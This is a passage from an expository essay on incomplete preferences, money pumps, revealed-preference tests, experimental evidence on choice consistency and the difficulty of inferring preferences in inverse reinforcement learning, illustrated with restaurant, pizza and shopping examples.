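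Benavoli and colleagues consider an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices and can either act or leave the decision to her. If it treats its estimate of her utility as certain, it will attribute her reversals to error and never defer to her. They note that the preference data used to train language models usually come from forced choices. Their proof assumes that people settle trade-offs with weights that vary only a little, but they say the same thing happens under other accounts. A merchant could make the assistant's mistake by reading 71% as a mild preference and offering a small discount on port to overcome it.

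### Utility functions that must all agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that completeness was doubtful, and suggested in 1944 that a theory without it would need a "many-dimensional" kind of utility, but they didn't work it out. Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels theirs but drops the axiom. He considered completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Duarte (2026) quotes this remark in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*.

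Aumann looked for a single function u that respects whatever preferences the agent does have. If the agent prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, and if it is indifferent, the two are equal. The converse can fail, because u also compares options the agent leaves unranked. The average in the table is such a function for the restaurant, since it puts both Burgundies above the house red. But it also puts the Burgundy above the port, which the restaurant doesn't, and the function alone doesn't show which of its rankings the restaurant actually has. In a correction published in 1964, Aumann said that one of his theorems was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions.

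Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solved the problem by using a set of functions. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries that are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. For any such preferences there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

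The agent prefers p to q if every function in the set U ranks p at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank p higher and others rank q higher, there is a gap between the two. Unlike Aumann's single function, U captures the agent's preferences exactly. For the restaurant, U could contain just the food score and the keeping score.

U could also contain the average of the two scores, or any other mixture with positive weights, because a wine that beats another on both scores also beats it on every such mixture. Dubra and colleagues prove that sets representing the same preferences can differ only in ways like this, apart from changes of scale and zero. The number of functions in U therefore doesn't measure how many separate concerns or voices the agent has inside it.

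An agent can leave options unranked because of its beliefs as well as its tastes. For example, it may find two bets hard to compare because it has no exact probability for rain. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) represents such agents with a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) proposes separate measures of how incomplete an agent's beliefs and tastes are. A merchant can do more about a gap that comes from beliefs, since information such as a weather forecast might close it.

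### Committees, firms and markets

Nau gives disagreement among decision makers as one reason to drop completeness. Even if each member of a group can rank the options, the group may not be able to. The simplest example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three people have to choose a drink for the office.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
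|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | tea | coffee | juice |
| Voter 2 | coffee | juice | tea |
| Voter 3 | juice | tea | coffee |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer tea to coffee, voters 1 and 2 prefer coffee to juice, and voters 2 and 3 prefer juice to tea. If the group decides by majority, it has the same circular preferences as the colleague in the money pump.

If the group acts only when everyone agrees, its ranking has gaps instead. For each pair of drinks at least one voter disagrees with the others, so the group doesn't rank any of the drinks above another. It does prefer good tea to stale tea, because every voter does. This group fits the multi-utility theorem, with one utility function for each voter, while the majority group doesn't, because its preferences aren't transitive. Anyone who trades with a group therefore needs to know its voting rule as well as its members' tastes.

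A firm fits the theorem to the extent that its decisions need joint consent. Suppose one of two partners cares about this year's profit and the other about the firm's reputation. They will approve any plan that improves both, but if a plan improves one at the expense of the other, the firm doesn't rank it against the status quo until one partner gives way. A firm with a single owner who decides everything needn't have such gaps in its ranking.

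*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) considered agents that keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. It argued that if such an agent's preferences aren't circular, they can be represented by a committee whose members can each veto any change, and that the committee is finite if the number of options is. For example, an agent might like pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and like a pizza with both toppings best, but refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. It behaves like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each has a veto.

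A reader asked which pizza the agent would take if it had neither. Wentworth replied that the agent's preferences don't determine this, and that the answer depends on how the committee works internally. So knowing every member's utility function might not be enough to predict which pizza the agent would take first.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. In a village where some families love fish and others love bread, what the village buys at given prices depends on which families are rich, so two villages with the same goods and the same people can respond differently to the same offer. The village also won't choose to move from one distribution of wealth to another, because whoever stood to lose would refuse. Wentworth concluded that a market has no utility function in general, even though nobody can exploit it. One commenter said this isn't too hard to show informally, but that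 nobody had really written it down formally. The commenter had helped search the economics literature and found no sufficiently general result.

### A money pump against gaps

If agents with gaps can be exploited, competition might eliminate them. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it in his defence of completeness. Let A be the Burgundy, A− the same Burgundy with a torn label, and B the port. The buyer prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either:

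A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, B ∥ A−.

The buyer starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the buyer may accept, since it doesn't prefer A. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and again the buyer may accept. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with a torn-label Burgundy when it could have kept one with a clean label. This can happen even if the buyer knew about both offers from the start.

The buyer's preferences allow this loss but don't force it, since the buyer could have refused each trade without going against any preference. The colleague with circular preferences was in a worse position, because each trade gave her something she preferred. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a buyer that has given up A will refuse A− and keep the port.

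The rule obviously prevents this loss, but the claim that it never makes the agent act against its preferences needs proof. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C.

1. If it goes on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Otherwise it would have taken A.
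2. Suppose B is worse than A. The rule then requires it to choose C.
3. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C.
4. But then A ≻ B and B ≻ C, so A ≻ C by transitivity, and both B and C are worse than A. This contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works for longer series of choices. Gustafsson would object to the rule's use of memory, since he holds that only the options still available should matter. But a buyer who remembers giving up a clean bottle isn't making an obvious mistake by refusing the torn one, and the rule doesn't leave the buyer worse off by its own preferences. The rule does make those preferences harder to infer from the buyer's choices. Two buyers with identical tastes can respond differently to the same offer of A− because only one of them has turned down A.

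Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general treatment. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses a plan that is acceptable now and that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences is invulnerable if it follows this rule, whether it knows what it will face or is uncertain but can assign probabilities. His results don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. Not all agents with gaps are invulnerable, though, because one that reasons backwards without his tie-breaking condition can still lose out.

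### Will agents fill their own gaps?

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, had argued in a conversation he wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that a market of utility maximizers would turn into a single utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the case with another pizza example. John and David have to share one pizza, and their utilities are as follows.

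| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree on how either topping compares with anchovy. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so they miss chances to get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps.

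John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would give up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would give up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they would then rank all five options, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

David might lose by this if the second kind of offer is much more common. Suppose that, over 100 dinners, John's concession would change 10 from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would change 40 others from anchovy to pepperoni. John would gain 70 units of utility and David would lose 20. So John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his only with probability 1/4, which they settle when they sign. On average, 10 dinners now change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the net effect is to replace 10 mushroom dinners with pepperoni. Each of them expects to gain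 10 units.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any case where an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. They conclude that such an agent has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until a utility function describes it. This function only has to rank the options. As one commenter pointed out, an agent with complete preferences maximizes expected utility only if its preferences also satisfy independence.

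The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which they acknowledge:

- John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that suit both, though they might be able to bet on the difference.
- They are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign. Neither accepts a worse pizza in the hope of a better one later, yet both plan ahead when they write the contract.
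- They can write and enforce the contract cheaply. A commenter noted that rational parties with private information sometimes fail to make deals that would benefit both.
- The swaps in question can actually occur. Another commenter imagined two people who each prefer to survive. No later trade can bring back the one who dies, so neither will accept the first step.

Thornley replied that they had considered only one decision rule, in which an agent refuses any trade that is worse on one of its utility functions. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it never makes a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If it has mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then pepperoni, it will make both trades, or at least not end up with mushroom. It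 does this without a contract and still leaves some options unranked.

A short-sighted agent would miss out on the pepperoni, but Thornley argued that this wouldn't give it a reason to change, since it wouldn't know what it had missed. Wentworth answered that an agent with foresight also has to know which trades will come, and that it usually doesn't. Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain offers. If the agent has an even chance of being offered pepperoni later, it can treat taking the anchovy as a lottery over what it would end up with, and compare this lottery with the mushroom.

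Thornley's reply works better for a single agent than for a group. One agent with two criteria can accept anchovy and then follow through. John can't count on David to follow through, because David would rather keep the anchovy once they have it. John needs David's promise, so separate people can have a reason to sign a contract when a single agent in the same position would not.

Thornley also conceded that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences before releasing it, if some kinds of offers were more likely than others. He further conceded that an agent that follows his rule may have no objection to completing its preferences, since doing so wouldn't make it act in any way it currently dislikes. If so, the agent could come to rank all its options even if leaving some unranked never caused it a loss.

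### How long a partner's gaps last

In the discussion of Petersen's post, he and Wentworth disagreed about whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule still has gaps in its preferences in any sense that matters. Wentworth argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't reveal a ranking. If the agent takes B from a choice of A, A+ and B, it might take A+ the next time. He compared it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but we still can't predict which it will choose tomorrow.

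Both are right, but about different predictions. A merchant halfway through a contract can treat the buyer's plan as settled, but she should rely on Petersen's account to predict what the buyer will order next year.

Unexpected offers can permanently settle a buyer's choice between some options it couldn't rank. Suppose the buyer gives up a fine Burgundy for port, and then someone offers it a lesser Burgundy. It originally couldn't rank the lesser Burgundy against the port, but its rule now makes it keep the port, as though it preferred the port. Petersen proves that if a buyer can rank any two Burgundies and any two ports, but no Burgundy against any port, new offers will never settle all its choices. However many new wines appear, there will always be at least one Burgundy and one port between which its choice is arbitrary. His proof leaves out chance events, and he only conjectures that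 they would make little difference.

Some agents may also want to get rid of their gaps. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) notes that some leading models treat gaps as temporary, and offers a model of agents who dislike them. But filling a gap doesn't always produce a utility function. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, a judge ranks options by fairness and uses efficiency only when fairness doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a is fairer than c, and b can't be compared with either for fairness. If c is more efficient than b, and b more efficient than a, the judge now prefers c to b, b to a, and a to c. These preferences form a cycle, which a trader can exploit more easily than the original gaps.

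A partner is most likely to fill gaps in its ranking when it trades the options often, can undo a bad swap, and has a rough idea of what offers will come. A restaurant that orders Burgundy and port every week, for example, may well settle on a rate of exchange between them. A group should fill its gaps sooner if its members can make binding agreements. I expect gaps to last when the options are rare or irreversible, or when a group's members disagree and can't compensate each other. For example, two co-owners who can't decide whether to sell their firm may never come to rank selling against keeping it.

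## Testing whether an agent's choices are consistent

A trader who knows what an agent bought, and the prices of everything it could have bought at the time, can test whether any utility function explains the purchases. The test uses revealed preferences, the preferences we attribute to an agent based on its choices. If a shopper buys a basket of apples when a basket of pears is cheaper, she reveals that she prefers the apples, since she could have bought the pears and had money left over. If she later buys the pears when the apples are cheaper, she reveals the opposite preference. No single utility function explains both purchases if she always wants more of something.

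### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

To state the test exactly, let x and y be bundles of goods. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations:

x R y if the agent bought x when y cost no more than x;

x P y if the agent bought x when y cost strictly less.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. If x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ, then xₙ P x₁ must not hold.

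A utility maximizer who always wants more will pass. Each R in the chain means that the first bundle has at least as much utility as the second, and the P means that the first has more. A forbidden circle would therefore give x₁ more utility than itself.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function explains every purchase in it. The function can be continuous, strictly increasing and concave, where concave roughly means that each extra helping adds no more than the last. Requiring it to be increasing matters, because a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any record. Requiring concavity as well excludes no further records, because any finite record of purchases at fixed prices that fits an increasing utility function also fits one that is increasing and concave.

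### Measuring a violation

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a simple example of a failure with two goods, apples and pears, in that order.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | $5 | $4 |
| Day 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | $5 | $4 |

Each day the shopper bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. She paid $5 each day, when the other day's bundle would have cost $4. Each bundle therefore stands in relation P to the other, so her choices violate GARP.

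A record either passes GARP or fails it, so economists also measure how badly a record fails. Afriat's efficiency index does this by making it harder for a purchase to reveal a preference. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the highest e that removes all the violations. Here, each purchase reveals a strict preference as long as 5e is greater than 4. The violation disappears once e falls to 4/5, so the index is 0.8. Loosely speaking, her purchases fit a utility function if we allow that she wasted a fifth of her money.

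The money pump index measures what a trader could take from her. On day 1 he sells her one apple and two pears for $5 and buys two apples and one pear for $4. On day 2 he sells her the two apples and the pear for $5 and buys back one apple and two pears for $4. His stock is what it was at the start, and he is $2 richer. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by the buyer's spending:

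[(5 − 4) + (5 − 4)] / (5 + 5) = 2/10 = 20%.

The two measures agree here, but they can differ a lot. Suppose someone pays $100 for bundle A when B costs $99, and later pays $100 for B when A costs $60. The money pump index is 41/200, or 20.5%. The efficiency index is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, because it is enough to break the circle at its weakest link, the $1 difference on the first day. If B had cost exactly $100 that day, the efficiency index would have been 1 even though the purchases violate GARP. *Revealed Rationality* also notes this defect.

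A trader can sometimes profit from a buyer who has done nothing odd. In another example from Lanier and colleagues, someone buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. Suppose that on each date a trader sells her the bundle she chooses and buys the bundle she chooses on the other date. He loses $2 on the first date and makes $4 on the second. But these might be festive goods, which people want more of at the time of year when they are expensive. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because on the first date the larger bundle cost more than she spent. GARP is violated only if there is a pump in which the trader makes money in every round.

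### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant completed 25 online problems, dividing a budget of points between two accounts in each. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from problem to problem. At the end, the computer picked one problem and one of its two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant received €0.25 for every point in that account.

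The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before the violations disappeared. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 on a harder test with 50 problems. Among the Dutch participants, the young scored about 5 percentage points higher than the old, and those with high incomes scored about 3 points higher than those with low incomes.

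Households also had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. This doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer, but the score probably measures more than skill with a computer mouse.

Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, grouping the purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small, with a money pump index of around 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household that spends $213 a month.

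Even those violations may not be real. The data record shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and paid less. When the researchers allowed for price errors about as large as the coupon discounts, those errors could explain every violation. The test is designed to favour this conclusion, but even when the researchers cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size, only about 5% of the violations were too big to explain.

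They checked only circles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles. All but one of the households that failed did so on some pair of periods. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average and median versions of the index are too hard to compute for large datasets. Lanier and colleagues propose a related measure that is easy to compute, the most that a trader could extract without losing money in any round.

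Neither study supports the view that a trader could easily exploit people with a money pump, or the view that people's purchases exactly maximize a utility function.

### What a pass leaves open

With some budgets, an agent will pass the test no matter what it buys. If a shopper has $10 on Monday and $20 on Tuesday, and prices don't change, she will satisfy GARP however she spends the money, because she couldn't have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday. Two choices can violate GARP only if relative prices change enough that the agent could have afforded each bundle when it bought the other.

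One way to judge a test is to see how often random choices would fail it. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their actual food budgets at random among the products. In each simulation, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the 494 real ones. Random choices can pass the test because someone who spends a random share of her budget on each product will, on average, buy less of a product when its price goes up, as a utility maximizer usually does. So if a real household passes, we can't conclude that it chose more purposefully than a random one.

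An agent can also get a perfect score by following a foolish rule. In the Dutch experiment, a participant who always put everything in the first account would have had an efficiency index of 1, because her choices would maximize the number of points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to count, so she could often have bought the same gamble for less by using the other account. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices a mirror image, in which the accounts and their prices swap places. An agent who cares only about money and chances should treat the two versions alike. With the mirrored choices included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

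Even a sensible agent's record may fit utility functions that predict quite different behaviour. Suppose another shopper buys two apples and one pear at prices (1, 2), then one apple and two pears at prices (2, 1). Each bundle cost $4 when the other cost $5, so she passes. One function that explains both purchases multiplies the number of apples a by the number of pears b. Afriat's proof gives a recipe for building another, which in this case comes out as

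U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

Under either function, she could not have bought anything better with her $4. Now suppose apples cost $1 and pears $3, and she has $6 to spend. She would buy three apples and a pear under the first function, but six apples under the second. So a stallholder who knows that she is perfectly consistent still doesn't know whether to order pears.

Someone who has only a household's grocery records knows even less about its preferences for other goods. To test food purchases on their own, Echenique and colleagues had to assume that a household's other spending affects its choice of food only through the money left over. The records don't show how the household would trade food for free time, and a record from one afternoon may be a poor guide to its choices next year.

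### Choices between gambles

GARP also doesn't test for expected utility, which requires more than a ranking without circles. The best-known evidence that people don't maximize expected utility comes from a pair of patterns named after the economist Maurice Allais. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives both in a form that we can fill in with numbers. Any remaining probability is the chance of getting nothing.

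| Gamble | Chance of $40 | Chance of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| B′ | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 |

Give nothing a utility of 0 and $40 a utility of 1, and let v be the utility of $30. Someone who maximizes expected utility then prefers

- A to B if v > 0.8;
- A to B′ if v > 0.2 + 0.75v, which again means v > 0.8;
- C to D if 0.25v > 0.2, which also means v > 0.8.

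So she must prefer the $30 side in all three choices or in none of them. Many people instead choose A, the certain $30, over B but prefer D to C. This is called the common ratio effect because C and D have a quarter of the winning chances of A and B. In the common consequence effect, people choose A over B′ but again prefer D to C. Replacing the 75% chance of $30 that A and B′ share with a 75% chance of nothing turns them into C and D. Both effects violate the independence axiom.

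This matters for bargaining because Nash's solution derives Ana's utilities from her choices between gambles. If those choices follow the common ratio effect, her choice between A and B implies that v is above 0.8, while her choice between C and D implies that it is below. Anyone calculating the solution has no obvious reason to rely on one choice rather than the other. Her behaviour may also be harder to predict. Ellis and Huang had an AI model predict 267 people's choices between gambles from 13 earlier choices. It was right 74% of the time, and was less accurate for people who showed Allais patterns more often.

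### Whether people stand by their violations

Savage once reversed one of his own preferences that violated his axioms, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, a trading partner could reasonably bargain on the basis of the consistent preferences the other party would have after some thought.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether 110 participants, mostly students, would follow rules of choice they had accepted. Participants were first offered rules that could choose between lotteries for them. The transitivity rule, for example, would pick A over C for anyone who had picked A over B and B over C. About 85% accepted the rules based on standard axioms, while only about 10% accepted absurd rules that reversed them. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and often broke the rules they had accepted. When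 shown these conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%.

Participants revised their lotteries in 66% of the conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of those with independence, the axiom that the Allais patterns violate. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people, which tested the rule that if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. They conclude that people treat violations of this rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but find no evidence that people treat violations of independence that way. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

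Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better than they are, so they left the absurd rules out. They let people revisit all their choices. They also picked gambles in which someone might break an axiom to avoid regret, such as when the gamble that looks better on paper pays nothing exactly when the other pays €30. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity.

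The studies' disagreement over transitivity probably has a lot to do with the gambles they used. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure comes from only 41 conflicts, and Herweg and colleagues looked for cases where people would have a reason to choose in a circle. A merchant who points out a circle in a buyer's choices should therefore expect him to correct it if it was a mistake, but not if her description of the goods leaves out something he dislikes about one of the comparisons.

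### Changing the answer to the same question

People also contradict themselves in a simpler way, by answering the same question differently when asked again. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten choices between pairs of lotteries, and repeated each choice several times among the others. 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. Even when the researchers then asked seven of the questions three times in a row, and told the students in advance, 71% gave different answers to the same question. Only one randomly selected answer across both parts counted for payment, so the students couldn't collect a mixture of prizes by varying their answers.

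Almost all the changes came where neither lottery was clearly better. No student changed their choice between 98 tokens and 103 tokens, but 45% did between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The difference in average payment doesn't explain this, since it was 5 tokens in the first question and 5.5 in the second. Differences in expected utility, which the researchers estimated from each student's attitude to risk, didn't explain it either.

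Some students seem to have varied their answers on purpose. In one round of each question, they could pay one token to have a coin toss decide, and 29% did so at least once. A maximizer of expected utility would never do this, because the toss is worth the average of the two lotteries, which can't exceed the value of the better one. Of the students who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) later found that most people randomized in most questions when they had the option, across wide ranges of prizes.

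Adeney, by contrast, used an experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to noisy choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences or a taste for mixtures. Agranov and Ortoleva's case against noise also depends on assuming that a student's tastes don't shift between a question and its immediate repetition. The cause matters to a merchant whose buyer's orders vary. If the variation is noise, she can average over the orders to find what he likes best, but if he wants variety, she should offer him a mixed case.

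### What random error can and cannot explain

A random utility model still assumes that the agent maximizes utility, but lets the utilities vary randomly. In the simplest version, each option has a fixed score, and every time the agent chooses, each score gets an independent random error from the same distribution. The agent picks the option with the highest total.

A model like this can easily explain a circle that someone observes once. Suppose a drinker gives tea a weight of 4, coffee 2 and juice 1, and chooses between any two drinks with chances in proportion to their weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a common form of random utility. She picks tea over coffee two times in three, coffee over juice two times in three, and tea over juice four times in five. If we ask her each question once, the chance that her answers form a circle is

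(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) = 8/45,

or about 18%. She has a single ranking, with tea on top, and anyone who asked often enough would find it.

But the model isn't infinitely flexible. The chance of picking one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores, and the gap from tea to juice is at least as large as the gap from tea to coffee or from coffee to juice. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this fact to test AI models for patterns that no single ranking with independent errors can produce. The condition is strong stochastic transitivity. Write p(x, y) for the chance of choosing x over y. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then

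p(x, z) ≥ the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

The restaurant that couldn't rank Burgundy against port fails this test. It always picks the better Burgundy over the ordinary one, and usually picks the ordinary one over the port. It should therefore always pick the better Burgundy over the port, but it does so just under 80% of the time. No set of scores can produce this pattern, so we need a model in which the restaurant's whole utility function varies along with its weight on food.

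Models that mix several rankings can explain more, including circles that don't go away with repetition. Suppose an agent picks one of Condorcet's three voters at random each time and follows that voter's ranking. Each ranking is consistent, but the agent will choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each two times in three, so its most frequent choices form a circle however often we ask.

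Even these mixtures have a limit. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so for any mixture of rankings,

p(tea, coffee) + p(coffee, juice) + p(juice, tea) ≤ 2.

An agent that made each of these choices 80% of the time would have a total of 2.4, and the colleague who always makes them has a total of 3. Switching between rankings of the drinks could never produce her behaviour. But a newcomer who has seen her answer each question only once can't rule out the drinker with a fixed ranking, the agent that follows a random voter, or a colleague who will repeat the same cycle of choices every day.

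## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

A trader can use consistency tests to learn that some utility function roughly fits her customer's choices. To decide what to offer him next, she needs to know which function it is, and that depends on which of his choices were mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses this problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a policy that maximizes total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that biologists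 have used this method to study animals, and compares it to revealed preference in economics.

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about the rule that turns those goals into behaviour, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this rule the agent's planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The simplest planner always takes the best action. People don't always do that, so most methods assume a planner that makes random mistakes.

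### Noisy rationality

The usual formula for such a planner gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliably it picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost never errs. The drinker who chose tea, coffee and juice in proportion to weights of 4, 2 and 1 fits this formula. If β is 1, tea is worth ln 4 to her, or about 1.39, coffee is worth 0.69 and juice 0.

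The formula works badly for people who keep making the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café without foreseeing that she will want to stop at a donut store when she gets close to it. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward's value to her falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that.

Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, and a wait of t minutes divides either value by 1 + t. At home, she is six minutes from the café and four from the donut store, so the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the donut 6/5, or 1.2. She sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 6 and the café, two minutes further on, only about 3.3, so she goes in. She does the same the next evening.

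Suppose an observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice values the café one unit more than the donut store or one unit less. On any evening, she is e (about 2.7) times as likely to buy a donut if she prefers the donut store than if she prefers the café. After ten evenings of donuts, he will put the odds that she prefers the donut store at e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Independent mistakes would tend to cancel out over many evenings, but Alice makes the same mistake every time.

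One remedy is to build her bias into the planner. The paper about Alice does this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, and other researchers have added attitudes to risk. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main alternative to adding these by hand is to learn the planner from data. But can an observer learn both what an agent wants and how it errs just by watching it?

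### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann answer no. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains an agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so she can predict what the agent will do in every situation.

Even from this, she can't infer anything about R, because any reward function can be paired with a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π whatever R is, so the pair (p, R) fits everything the agent does.

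Suppose a man with a market stall sells a certain book to anyone who offers $5 or more. Offers come in whole dollars, and he refuses $4. Here are three explanations of his behaviour.

| | Reward for selling at $5 | Reward for selling at $4 | Reward for keeping the book | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational seller | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational seller | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
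| Seller with no goals | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sells at $5 or more, whatever the rewards |

The rational seller wants money and values the book at $4.50. The anti-rational seller wants to sell the book for as little as possible but always chooses wrongly. The seller with no goals acts out of habit.

Watching the man for longer won't help us choose between the three explanations, because we can extend each of them to fit whatever he does next. If we knew he was rational, we could learn more about his goals by seeing him in other circumstances.

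### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The rational seller seems the obvious choice, and one might think this is because it is the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. Their argument has four steps.

1. Every explanation (p, R) contains the policy, because we can get π by applying p to R. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
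2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to write down some degenerate explanations. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else, much like Shah's utility function over histories. A third reverses both parts of that pair.
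3. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail.

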